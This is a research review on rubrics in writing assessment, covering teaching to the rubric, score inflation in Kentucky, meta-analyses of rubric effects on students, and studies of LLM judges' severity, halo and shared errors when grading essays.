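The study relies on teachers' own accounts, and the teachers knew that high stakes might eventually follow. Even so, consequences that hadn't yet arrived are unlikely to explain all of their behaviour. A teacher who is new to a subject also has a good reason to follow its official description.

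Some teachers also prepared students in ways that changed what the scores meant. A substantial minority assigned simpler versions of a problem before the one intended for the portfolio. This is reasonable teaching, but if students practise enough similar problems, the final one no longer shows whether they can solve an unfamiliar problem.

### Scores that rose too fast in Kentucky

Kentucky provides better evidence on the last step because researchers could compare its scores with results from other tests. In the early 1990s, the state introduced the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), which relied substantially on performance tasks. Policymakers hoped such tests would avoid the inflated scores and poor teaching associated with multiple-choice tests.

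In a 1998 RAND study, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the gains on KIRIS with those on NAEP and the ACT, a college admission test:

| Subject and students | Change on the outside test, compared with a large gain on KIRIS |
|---|---|
| Fourth-grade reading, 1992–94 | No matching gain on NAEP |
| Fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics, 1992–94 | A gain on NAEP about one-quarter as large, and typical of other states |
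| High-school reading and mathematics | No matching gain on the ACT |
| High-school science | A gain on the ACT about one-fifth as large |

Cech (2008) reports in *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB* that fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP fell slightly. The contrast with KIRIS is striking because Kentucky had designed KIRIS partly around NAEP's frameworks. But Neal (2013) cautions in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* that two tests never cover exactly the same content, so some real learning that shows up on one may not show up on the other.

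Kentucky's later results were better. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that fourth-graders' NAEP reading scores rose significantly between 1994 and 1998, even when the analysis accounted for students excluded from the test. Children's reading may well have improved by then, but this doesn't explain why KIRIS scores had already risen so much.

Coaching on old questions is the most likely explanation for part of the inflation. Schools with large gains on KIRIS tended to have an unusually large gap between their results on reused questions and on new ones. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, a survey of teachers and principals by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

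The Kentucky case is therefore strong evidence that open-ended tests can produce inflated scores, but weak evidence that rubrics cause the inflation, because a teacher can drill last year's questions without looking at the scoring criteria. In his interviews, Hillocks also found little formulaic writing in Kentucky, so a state can largely avoid that problem and still have inflated scores in other subjects.

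Neal argues that the features that make test scores comparable also make coaching worthwhile. Testing companies often reuse questions to compare one year's students with the next, and in many systems at least a fifth of a test comes from the previous year. Companies also favour question formats that have worked well before, which makes new questions predictable.

Mabry (1999) makes a related argument in *Writing to the Rubric* that, although standardised scoring improves reliability, standardised essays are not good writing because good writing requires individual expression. Evidence that scores are reliable can't refute this claim, because it is about what good writing is. The argument also doesn't establish how much students' writing changes when teachers use a rubric.

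Neal proposes two testing systems. One would track students' achievement with little at stake, while the other would judge teachers using new questions in less predictable formats. A school could apply the same idea to writing by occasionally setting an unfamiliar task and asking readers to judge qualities that its usual rubric omits.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* offers another explanation, arguing that lax test security causes score inflation whatever the stakes, and that artificial gains are, if anything, associated with the absence of high stakes. Better security might well have reduced the advantage of reused questions in Kentucky. But it couldn't stop teachers from teaching to a rubric, because students need to see the criteria to learn from them.

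### The dispute over rubrics

Teachers often criticize particular uses of rubrics rather than rubrics in general. Machera (2019), in *I Am an English Teacher. Rubrics Are No Way to Teach Writing*, accepts that a rubric can help with a complex project when students don't know what the teacher wants, but finds rubrics stultifying for essays in high-school English. Thomas Newkirk, writing in Education Week in 2000, criticized state tests as much as rubrics. He complained that the tests were drawing teachers into "prompt-and-rubric" teaching that left out the human response to writing.

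Bob Broad makes the stronger claim that traditional rubrics prevent writing teachers from being truthful about what they value and teach (quoted by Martins in *Scoring Rubrics and the Material Conditions of Our Relations with Students*). If a teacher values surprise or humour but gives points only for organisation and grammar, students will reasonably conclude that surprise and humour don't count. Adding them to the rubric might not help much, since students could insert jokes just to earn the points.

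In *Assessment as learning*, Torrance (2007) studied older students in academic and vocational courses at schools and colleges, in work-based training and in adult education. Clear criteria supported coaching, practice and feedback aimed at raising achievement, but they also encouraged students to treat learning as a means of meeting the criteria, which Torrance calls "criteria compliance". Some of that compliance may be useful, especially in vocational training. A trainee electrician who learns every item on a safety checklist has learned something important, even if the only motive was to pass.

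Popham's 1997 article for ASCD, an association of educators, helps explain why some criteria narrow teaching more than others. He describes a test that shows a cross-section of a vacuum bottle and asks which materials had to be invented before such bottles could become common. The test's scoring criteria concern only the features of that picture. They make scoring quick and consistent, but teaching them won't help students with a different scientific problem. Popham prefers three to five criteria that teachers can teach and students can use on many tasks, even if raters agree less often.

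Teachers need criteria that transfer between tasks, but they also need example papers that meet those criteria. Developing an idea with specific details is a teachable skill that applies to almost any essay, but in Texas the example papers given high scores did it weakly.

The main defence of rubrics is Ernesto Panadero and Anders Jonsson's 2020 review of English-language books and journal articles that criticised them. *Revitalising rubrics*, by Campbell and Bokhove, reports that the review found many critics relied on anecdotes, overstated their claims or misunderstood earlier research. Panadero and Jonsson blamed high stakes for narrowing the curriculum. They also argued that studies tend to contradict the charge that rubrics lead students merely to comply with criteria, since students use rubrics to understand expectations, manage their own learning and improve their performance.

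They are right that an anecdote about one stifled student can't establish a general effect. But evidence of better performance doesn't rule out narrowing. If researchers score the work with the same rubric that students received, a student who improves only on the listed qualities will appear to have improved overall. Blaming high stakes for the narrowing is also an incomplete defence, because Vermont's teachers changed their lessons before the stakes were high.

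None of this evidence cleanly separates the effect of a rubric from the effect of stakes, but a classroom experiment could. In *The effects of instructional rubrics on learning to write*, Andrade compared eighth-graders who received rubrics for three essays with others who wrote the same essays without them. A similar study could make the grade count for only half of each group, then have readers who had never seen the rubric judge the essays on qualities it omitted. If those qualities suffered only when the grade counted, Panadero and Jonsson's argument would have much stronger support.

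### Holistic rubrics

Holistic scoring doesn't prevent narrowing. Texas gave each paper one overall score, with 2 as the pass mark and 4 at the top, and teachers still concentrated on elaboration. A holistic rater may be free to reward an original argument, but teachers can only prepare students for what the guide and example papers suggest will score well.

Analytic rubrics may themselves add some pressure to narrow teaching. In Vermont, a good mathematics problem that suited only five of the seven criteria could cost students points on the other two, so teachers had a reason to avoid it. With one overall score, they might have been more willing to use it. This is a plausible advantage of holistic rubrics, but testing it would require comparing the two methods with the same tasks, examples and stakes. Even comparative judgement, which needs no list of criteria, could lead to formulaic work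 if schools published the winning essays and students learned to copy them.

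## Does giving learners the rubric improve their work?

Students who work with a rubric usually get higher scores than students who don't, but the gain varies widely, and researchers often measure it with the same rubric the students had. Handing out a rubric does little by itself. Students seem to gain more when they use it to check a draft and then revise. It is much less clear whether they later write better without one.

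A teacher can hand out the rubric, explain it with examples, have students assess drafts with it, or write it with the class. Most experiments combine at least two of these, so a gain may not come from the rubric itself. A class that studies a model essay, receives a rubric and revises a draft might have improved just as much without the rubric.

### The average effect

*Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and Self-Efficacy* (Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments comparing students who used rubrics with students who didn't. The table gives the differences between the groups in standard deviations. Self-regulated learning means planning, monitoring and adjusting one's own work, and self-efficacy is confidence in one's ability to do a task.

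| Outcome | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Likely range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 21 | 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.83 | −0.56 to 1.70 |
| Improvement in performance since a first test | 12 | 0.38 | 0.02 to 0.75 | −0.75 to 1.51 |
| Self-regulated learning | 5 | 0.23 | −0.15 to 0.60 | −0.65 to 1.10 |
| Self-efficacy | 4 | 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.29 | 0.07 to 0.29 |

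If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.57 means the average student with a rubric scores higher than about 72% of students without one. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, perhaps because those with disappointing results went unpublished. Correcting for this publication bias lowers the estimate to 0.45 if the bias is moderate and 0.33 if it is severe. At 0.33, the average student with a rubric would still outscore about 63% of those without one.

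The range of effects expected in a new study matters more to a teacher than the average effect, because it implies that students given the rubric would do worse in about one setting in six. The range for self-efficacy looks much narrower only because four studies happened to find similar effects. A 2017 meta-analysis of self-assessment found lower self-efficacy among students who used rubrics, perhaps because a detailed list of requirements makes a task look harder.

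Panadero and colleagues tested eleven possible reasons for the variation in performance, including students' age and the number of criteria in the rubric, but none explained it reliably. In secondary schools, for example, the average effect was 0.13 in the first analysis but 0.99 in the second.

They also couldn't separate the effect of the rubric from that of self-assessment or peer assessment, because they judged that every study included at least one of the two. But the same team's follow-up, *Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025), classes three of the studies as having neither. The reviewers seem to have had trouble working out from the published descriptions what students had done. A separate meta-analysis, *The Impact of Self-assessment on Academic Performance*, puts the effect of self-assessment in general at 0.37, so self-assessment could account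 for much of the gain that studies attribute to rubrics.

### Handing out the rubric and explaining it

In Andrade's 2001 study, 242 Californian eighth-graders wrote three essays with or without rubrics. The study came close to testing a rubric on its own, because a teacher or researcher explained each rubric but nobody trained the students to assess their drafts. Students with rubrics scored higher than the control group only on the second essay, for which the study had just 37 papers, all from one school. On the third essay, girls with the rubric may have done slightly worse than girls without it.

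The rubrics did teach students what their teachers were looking for. When Andrade asked how teachers tell an excellent essay from a very good one, students in the control group at one school mostly mentioned spelling, punctuation and neatness. Those who had received rubrics also mentioned word choice, voice and accurate information. Many apparently knew that good writing needs vivid words but couldn't yet come up with them.

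Other students may not understand the criteria at all. Jonsson, in *Rubrics as a way of providing transparency in assessment* (2014), describes earlier research in which students couldn't recognise "a clear and justified conclusion" even after an instructor had described one. He also observed a teacher of future estate agents explain a rubric for house inspections by comparing house inspections to inspections of old cars, and show the class real examples of good reasoning. Some students in the courses he studied used the criteria to check their work without being told to. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that their work improved.

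In Andrade and Du (2005), *Student Perspectives on Rubric-Referenced Assessment*, fourteen undergraduates said that rubrics helped them focus, earn better grades and feel less anxious. But most of these older students also tended not to read a rubric all the way through, and some seemed to treat it as a list of one teacher's demands, which resembles the "criteria compliance" that Torrance described.

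Strong students may also gain more from having a rubric. In *The impact of rubrics and scripts*, 134 university students did group tasks in econometrics with a rubric, a script (a set of prompts to follow while working) or neither. Among those who had the rubric, students with very high previous grades gained most. If this is common, handing out a rubric could widen the gap between strong and weak students.

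### Checking a draft with coloured pencils

In *Putting Rubrics to the Test*, Andrade, Du and Wang (2008) had 116 third- and fourth-graders write stories or essays. Some of the children first read a model story or essay, discussed it and listed the qualities that made it good. They then received a rubric and used it to check their first drafts. For the criterion "clearly states an opinion", a child underlined those words on the rubric with a coloured pencil, then underlined or circled the opinion in the draft. A child who couldn't find one wrote a reminder to add it to the final version. The comparison group also listed the qualities of good writing and reviewed their drafts, but without a model or a rubric.

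The children who used the rubric scored higher in total and on individual criteria. Jonsson and colleagues list three effects from the study, ranging from 0.66 to 0.99, and an effect of 0.66 from a similar study in middle schools. These gains are larger than the average in the meta-analysis, but they come from the model, the rubric and the guided self-assessment together.

Andrade, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Rubric-Referenced Self-Assessment and Self-Efficacy for Writing*, tested whether the same kind of lessons made children in 18 classes more confident. The two groups spent almost the same time writing, 159 and 156 minutes on average, so extra practice can't explain a difference in confidence. Confidence rose in both groups as the children wrote, and it rose more among girls who used the rubric than among girls who didn't. Children had rated their confidence at 83 out of 100 before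 they began, which left little room for it to rise.

The 2009 study assigned whole classes to each group, not at random but by balancing the groups for grade and earlier use of rubrics. Andrade also helped teach the lessons, which made them more consistent, but a teacher working alone from a handout may not get the same results.

An earlier study, Andrade and Boulay (2003), *Role of Rubric-Referenced Self-Assessment in Learning to Write*, tested how much self-assessment adds to a rubric. Every student received rubrics, and some also had two lessons in assessing their drafts. The lessons seemed to raise girls' scores on a historical fiction essay but had no clear effect on boys' scores, and neither boys nor girls improved on an essay about literature. Two lessons may have been too few. The model essay may also account for some of the effect in the 2008 study.

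College students may not need a detailed rubric to review a draft. In *College Students' Use of a Writing Rubric*, the type of self-assessment tool made no difference to the quality of a five-page paper. Students with a long rubric reported more productive self-assessment than those with an open-ended tool, but this is weak evidence of a benefit because their papers were no better.

None of this shows that students become more accurate judges of their own work. The children with coloured pencils looked for evidence in their drafts but didn't grade themselves, and the 2023 meta-analysis didn't cover accuracy. As evidence that undergraduates can use rubrics effectively, Andrade and Du cite a study in which biology students rated one another's talks, but it may be easier to be objective about a classmate than about oneself. A direct test would compare students' scores for their own drafts with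 independent raters' scores, before and after practice. It should check leniency separately from ranking.

### Writing the rubric with students

Andrade writes in ASCD's *Self assessment through rubrics* that she often creates all or part of a rubric with her students, because thinking about what counts as quality helps them understand the task. But in the 2009 study, she and her colleagues gave similar or identical rubrics to all the classes that used them, to compare results. The qualities that children listed after reading the model always matched the rubric they received in the next lesson. A class can apparently work out much of a rubric from one good example, but the study can't show whether this improves the children's writing.

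In *New study says student self assessment effective*, a post on his education blog, Ferlazzo (2019) took the 2017 meta-analysis to show that rubrics were effective for self-assessment only after students had helped to create them. Teachers should be cautious about relying on this second-hand summary. Even if the summary is accurate, the meta-analysis measured self-regulated learning and self-efficacy, so it can't show that students who help write a rubric produce better work.

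### What successful lessons had in common

Jonsson and colleagues examined 15 of the better-designed studies from the 2023 meta-analysis to find out why the results were uneven. The effects they list range from −0.25 to 1.62. They counted an effect above the median of 0.41 as a success, which gave seven successful studies, six unsuccessful and two mixed. In the successful studies, someone usually explained what the rubric meant and how to use it. Students then produced work, got feedback or assessed themselves, and revised.

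That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. By the paper's own classification, five of the seven successful studies clearly had all these features, and so did three of the six unsuccessful ones. With so few studies, chance could easily produce that difference.

Jonsson and colleagues think the rubrics were to blame in the three exceptions. In one, fourth-graders had to explain whether sugar dissolves faster as cubes or as loose crystals. The rubric required science words, details and an answer that made sense, none of which would help a child who didn't know how sugar dissolves. Another science rubric had the same problem, and the third was too hard for primary-school children to interpret. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing which studies had failed and recommend treating their findings as hypotheses.

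Poor reporting makes such hypotheses hard to check. In *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking*, Ellison (2026) examined 63 studies from higher education and could fully classify the rubrics in only 39. Staff and students had written the rubric together in just three of those, and 27 reported no quality check on it. No design feature was common to all the studies in which grades improved.

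Rubric design may still matter despite the findings of Ellison's review, because a feature can help without appearing in every success. At least 36 of the 39 studies shared the rubric with students and none clearly kept it secret, so the review couldn't compare shared rubrics with secret ones. Only two studies used holistic scoring, too few to show whether analytic or holistic rubrics are better for learning.

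### When the rubric also measures the gain

Panadero and colleagues acknowledge that using rubrics to score students' work may make the effects look larger. For example, one of Andrade's assignments asked eighth-graders to argue for or against a Californian law requiring education until age 16 and support their opinion with strong arguments. The rubric also gave credit for considering reasons against their own claim, which the assignment didn't mention. Students without the rubric could therefore lose points for leaving out something they hadn't been asked to include. However, this essay was one of the two on which the rubric made no difference to scores.

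A gain of this kind can still be a real improvement. Andrade points out that people often leave out opposing arguments they could answer because they don't think of them. A reminder can make the essay better, but the student may forget to address opposing arguments next time without one.

A second measure, such as scores from readers who have never seen the rubric, would help show how much of the gain is general. Suppose these readers' scores correlate at .70 with rubric scores. Students who normally score 0.57 standard deviations higher on the rubric should then score about .70 × 0.57 = 0.40 standard deviations higher with the readers. If giving students the rubric raised their rubric scores by the same 0.57 but barely raised the readers' scores, the students would mainly have learned to satisfy the rubric.

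The closest evidence on this point is discouraging. One of the 15 studies tested university students' knowledge of structural engineering. Six of its eight effects were between 0 and 0.11, but the other two were 0.38 and 0.74. Even this measure may not have been independent, because the study also used rubrics to evaluate the students' knowledge.

Transfer may depend on how much subject knowledge the new task requires. A student who learns to support an opinion can do so in many essays, but a child who learns to give details about dissolving sugar still has to learn what distinguishes one leaf from another to describe leaves well. Panadero and colleagues leave open how long the benefits last and whether students carry what they learn about using rubrics into other subjects. A simple test would be to have both groups write another essay a few months later, without a rubric.

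### Language models that see the rubric

In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer open-ended questions and stopped showing them the rubric partway through. Their method, RuscaRL, has a model write eight answers to each question. At first, the request for one answer includes all the rubric's criteria, the request for another includes none, and the rest include some. An LLM judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion, and the resulting points are the reward. Between about 16% and 24% of the way through training, the criteria almost disappear from the requests. On 500 new medical questions, a small model's score rose from 23.4 to 56.4. It reached 52.0 when it trained on rubric scores without ever seeing the criteria, but only 36.8 when it saw them throughout, which suggests that it came to rely on them. As in many of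 the student studies, the test also used rubrics, which weakens the result, and the model gained less than two points on two multiple-choice medical tests. The comparison with students fails because training directly adjusts the model towards answers that the judge scores highly, so the criteria affect even a model that never sees them. A student can read a rubric, ask what it means and decide to ignore part of it, and a control group of students usually writes without any influence from the rubric.

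## Do AI graders show the same errors as human raters?

LLM judges make the same kinds of errors as human raters, but in different proportions. They differ from one another in severity far more than trained raters do, but there is no good evidence that they are more prone to halo. Asking one judge to score an essay again makes the score steadier but not more accurate. Adding judges from other companies helps only to a limited extent, because different judges tend to make the same mistakes.

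The research on human raters suggests looking for differences in severity, halo across criteria, and scores that are consistent but wrong.

### Severity

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 judges on 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which gives up to 200 points on each of five criteria. The other 1,400 were English essays that two trained raters had scored. Each judge scored each essay three times.

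On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a spread of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Yet all 12 judges' totals correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56, so a school choosing a judge by correlation would learn almost nothing about its severity. Such gaps lower QWK, but QWK doesn't reveal them either. Llama 3.3 70B had a QWK of .38 and Claude Opus 4.5 had .36, although Opus scored the essays 157 points lower.

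The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody recorded who gave them. This makes each judge's true harshness uncertain, but it doesn't affect the spread between judges.

The English essays allow a fairer comparison with people. The two trained raters' averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while the most lenient and most severe AI judges were 15% to 33% apart. A group of eleven judges is more likely than a pair of people to include an extreme scorer, so Sunkavalli also compared the standard deviations of severity, which were about 8 to 15 times as large among the judges as between the trained raters. These ratios are rough because only two people scored each set of essays. Every judge was harsher than the trained raters on all the sets it scored.

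The judges had only a short rubric, whereas the raters had training meant to remove differences in severity. The judges look more like the briefly trained Dutch raters in the study by Bouwer and colleagues. Differences in severity accounted for 18% of the variance in scores among those raters and 17% among the judges on the Brazilian essays.

The type of rubric also affected severity. When 11 of the judges gave some of the Brazilian essays a single holistic score instead of five criterion scores, their severity shifted by up to 0.79 of a standard deviation, with some becoming harsher and others more lenient. A school therefore can't measure a judge's severity with an analytic rubric and assume it will be the same with a holistic one.

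Correcting for severity helps, but not enough for decisions about individual students. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate the average gap and added it to Nova Lite's scores. These wrong fails dropped to 10% of essays, but the share that passed on Nova Lite's scores and failed on the human ones rose to 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions still differed. Adding the same amount to every score can't correct differences in how the model and the human raters rank the essays.

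### How much of the rubric to give a judge

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared five judges' scores with human scores on three large sets of essays. The best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of .60 on American school essays with one holistic score. Its best average was .32 on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners with six criterion scores, and .41 on DREsS, another set of learners' essays with three criteria.

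Some of the apparent advantage of holistic scoring in these figures probably comes from differences in the essays and the scales. None of the sets had both holistic and analytic scores. The human holistic scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.01 compared with .58 to .69 for the ELLIPSE criteria, which tends to raise QWK.

Comparing two versions of the instructions is more informative, because both were used on the same essays. One version gave the judge only the scale and the names of any criteria, and the other added the full rubric text. The full text raised agreement for all five judges on essays scored holistically, but usually lowered it on individual criteria. Kucia and colleagues suggest that a long rubric gives the model too many competing demands.

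Severity explains the result better. QWK depends on the correlation $r$ between the judge's scores and the human scores, their standard deviations $s_j$ and $s_h$, and the average gap $d$ between them:

$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2\,r\,s_j\,s_h}{s_j^2 + s_h^2 + d^2}$$

Solving for $r$ shows whether the full text changed how Llama 3.1 70B ranked the essays:

| Essays | QWK, short then full text | Average gap from human scores | Implied correlation |
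|---|---|---|---|
| American, one holistic score | .53, then .60 | −0.39, then −0.05 | .62, then .61 |
| ELLIPSE, six criteria | .32, then .24 | −0.66, then −0.83 | .51, then .50 |
| DREsS, three criteria | .41, then .39 | −0.19, then −0.34 | .47, then .47 |

*Correlations calculated from the published figures for each score, then averaged over the criteria.*

The full rubric text barely changed how the judge ranked the essays. It made the judge less severe on the holistic essays and more severe on the criteria, and QWK rose or fell accordingly. The calculation is approximate because the published figures are rounded and averaged over two parts of each set. Still, it suggests a longer rubric mostly shifted the judge's scores up or down the scale, which is easier to fix than a bad ranking. In Sunkavalli's data, 30 human-scored essays gave nearly as much improvement as 100.

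With the short instructions, Llama 3.1 70B scored ELLIPSE essays more than a point lower than the human raters did on grammar and conventions, on a five-point scale, but only 0.12 lower on cohesion. The human raters may have forgiven errors that didn't obscure the meaning. The instructions also didn't tell the model that the writers were learning English.

Newer models were just as harsh on these essays. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash score a sample of them. Human raters put 36% of scores at the top two levels, while no model put more than about 4% there. On average, Luna scored 1.28 levels below the human scores and Gemini 0.77 levels below. Rounding half-levels up in the human scores accounts for about 0.23 levels of each gap.

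Automated graders aren't always this severe. Perplexity's Decider, a model that chooses among fixed answers without writing an explanation, matched the human level on 51.0% of these scores, almost as often as one human rater matched the others (51.4%). The three LLM judges matched it on only 14% to 30%. Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain why the Decider did so much better.

### Halo

Sunkavalli measured halo by adjusting for each essay's overall quality, the difficulty of each criterion and the judge's severity. If what remains of a judge's scores is still correlated across criteria, that suggests halo.

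The planned comparison used the Brazilian rubric for the judges and English rubrics for the people, so the two figures weren't comparable. Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score two of the English sets on the same criteria as the trained raters:

| Essays | Median judge | Range of judges | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .19 | .07 to .36 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .37 | .27 to .58 | .53 and .59 |

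No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set, but the table doesn't establish that judges show less halo than people, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. When the analysis left out the judges, the same human raters' halo figures ranged only from .00 to .26. One possible reason is that the scores came from 11 judges and two people, so the estimate of each essay's quality mostly reflected the judges' scores. If both people admired something the judges missed, all their criterion scores would rise, which would look like halo.

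Unlike a human rater, an AI judge can score each criterion in a separate request, with no record of its earlier scores. Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper judges on 125 Brazilian essays. Median halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. The test was small and wasn't part of the original plan. Some halo remained, as it did when Lai and colleagues had different people score each criterion. Separate requests still go to the same model, so an impressive vocabulary could raise an essay's score on every criterion.

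Less halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores, as Pulakos found with human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch tested accuracy directly by having three LLM judges score one criterion at a time and then the whole rubric at once. Both methods gave a separate verdict on each criterion, so this wasn't a test of holistic scoring. The judges scored work from nine sets, including essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and dialogues. Of 27 comparisons, only two differences clearly survived a correction for the number of tests, and both favoured scoring the whole rubric at once.

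On ELLIPSE, reading the whole rubric raised exact agreement by about six points for both Luna and Gemini. It also made them less severe, which probably explains much of the gain. The effect differed by criterion. Luna's accuracy rose from 13% to 31% on syntax but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion. Across the other eight sets together, neither method was clearly more accurate.

Scoring each criterion separately is therefore most worth trying when the report will show a profile of strengths and weaknesses. In this experiment, it took about five times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the judge writes a verdict and explanation for every criterion either way.

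### Whether criterion scores add anything

Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, asked three judges for a holistic score and for scores on individual criteria, one criterion per request, for 140 English essays, nearly all by learners. They compared these scores with the combined judgement of 12 human raters, chosen from 80 for their consistency. The table shows how well each kind of score ranked the essays on three of the ten criteria.

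| Rater | Complexity: criterion score, holistic score | Logicality: criterion score, holistic score | Willingness to communicate: criterion score, holistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .85, .93 | .81, .92 | .34, .91 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .75, .74 | .77, .76 | .46, .75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .81, .76 | .82, .77 | .55, .72 |
| One human rater | .74, .76 | .72, .76 | .70, .75 |

*Rank correlations with the reference score for that criterion.*

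GPT-4.1's holistic score was a better guide to all three criteria than its criterion scores, and the same was true of a single human rater. Llama 3.1's criterion scores were a better guide than its holistic score to complexity and logicality, and so were Qwen's, though only by a very small margin.

The reference scores explain much of this. The human raters' combined holistic scores correlated at .98 or .99 with their combined scores on each of these criteria, so a judge that predicted overall quality well could repeat that one score for every criterion and still do very well on this test. The raters had given their holistic score first, which may have raised these correlations.

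Bannò and colleagues tested whether a rater could flag the criteria on which a student was unusually weak or strong compared with that student's own average. They scored success from 0 to 100, rewarding correct flags and penalising false alarms more than misses. Flagging everything would score about 12. GPT-4.1 averaged 34 for weaknesses and 32 for strengths, while one human rater averaged 31 and 35.

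The researchers concluded that the judges were better at finding weaknesses and people at finding strengths. The differences are small for such a broad conclusion, and Llama 3.1 averaged 36 for strengths, slightly above the human rater. All the figures are also somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each criterion using the same essays. The average of two human raters did better than any of the judges, so a school that wants to report profiles would be better off using more than one human rater.

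### Asking again, or asking another judge

Nine of Sunkavalli's 12 judges were consistent enough when rescoring the same essays that a single score had a reliability of at least .80. Averaging two scores was enough for the other three to reach that level. Much of the variation came from temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. At a temperature of zero, one judge gave identical scores every time.

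The AI judges' consistency did not make them accurate. Sunkavalli compared each judge's typical error on the English essays with the typical gap between the two trained raters. Even the best judge's error was smaller than that gap on only one of four essay sets.

Averaging scores from different companies' judges could cancel their biases if those biases differ. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with Jev, a commercial model that, like the Decider, only chooses among fixed answers. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets and checked what the three LLM judges had answered. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, apart from a shared tendency to score low, the figure would have been about 50%.

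The pattern persisted when the judges reasoned for longer (97%) and when the researchers used more expensive models from the same companies (95%). The judges also agreed more with one another than with the human scores on all seven sets. For example, average QWK on chatbot replies was .66 between judges and .31 between judges and people. The median verdict of three LLM judges was never clearly better than that of the most accurate single judge.

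Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Where several people had scored the work, they disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The raters may also have followed conventions that the rubric didn't state. In either case, adding more judges would bring the average closer to the judges' common standard, not to the human raters' standard.

Averaging scores helps more when much of the disagreement between raters has no pattern, as in the 1961 ETS study. The average score from many AI graders can look more reliable than the average from many people and still be further from the right score.

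### Why consistency and agreement don't establish validity

Internal consistency measures whether answers that satisfy one criterion also tend to satisfy the others. For a yes/no checklist, researchers often calculate it with a coefficient called KR-20:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}{s^2}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of criteria, $p_i$ is the share of answers that satisfy criterion $i$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the totals. The formula does not use the correct verdicts.

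In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed 210 science answers so that the correct verdict on each of ten criteria was known in advance, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge them. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, 4.7% of the judge's verdicts on individual criteria were wrong. KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, was .522 for the judge's verdicts and .523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked about as consistent.

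In simulations with the same error rate, the reliability coefficient KR-20 ranged from .01 to .68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. A school could therefore raise KR-20 just by testing the grader on a mix of excellent and terrible answers.

Errors can also raise the coefficient, as halo does with human raters. Haiku's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, and KR-20 would have been only about .47 if the errors had been independent. Zhu notes that Feuer and colleagues used a similar coefficient to compare four judges on one benchmark. Using the same answers for every judge makes the comparison fairer, but a judge with clustered errors could still rank above a more accurate one.

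When compared with the correct verdicts, Haiku, the judge, accepted 10.4% of points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. A teacher reviewing its verdicts would therefore check the "yes" verdicts first.

An LLM judge could also agree with people fairly often without assessing whether the answers it grades are correct. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark. Using only surface features such as length and formatting, the program matched 67% of the votes, compared with 50% for guessing.

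Chen and colleagues also tested whether seven judges noticed when an edit made a scientific claim overstate its evidence. Some edits were harmless, such as changing the word order, and others changed the meaning, such as replacing "in this basin" with "in all basins". Three human annotators checked which edits made the claim stronger. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of those that changed the meaning. They were especially likely to miss the removal of a cautious word such as "may".

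The judges were steady partly because the researchers set each one's cut-off so that it ignored at least 90% of harmless edits. With a looser cut-off, the judges would have caught more changes in meaning but also flagged more harmless edits. At the chosen cut-offs, even the best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the changes in meaning.

A school could run a similar check by adding spelling errors to some of its own essays and removing the supporting evidence from others. If adding spelling errors lowers the argument score, or removing evidence doesn't lower it, the criterion scores don't measure what they're supposed to measure, even if they're consistent.

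### Which models the evidence covers

| Study | Models used as judges |
|---|---|
| Sunkavalli | Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5; Amazon Nova Lite, Nova 2 Lite and Nova Pro; Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick; Qwen3 32B |
| Kucia and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B; GPT-OSS 20B and 120B |
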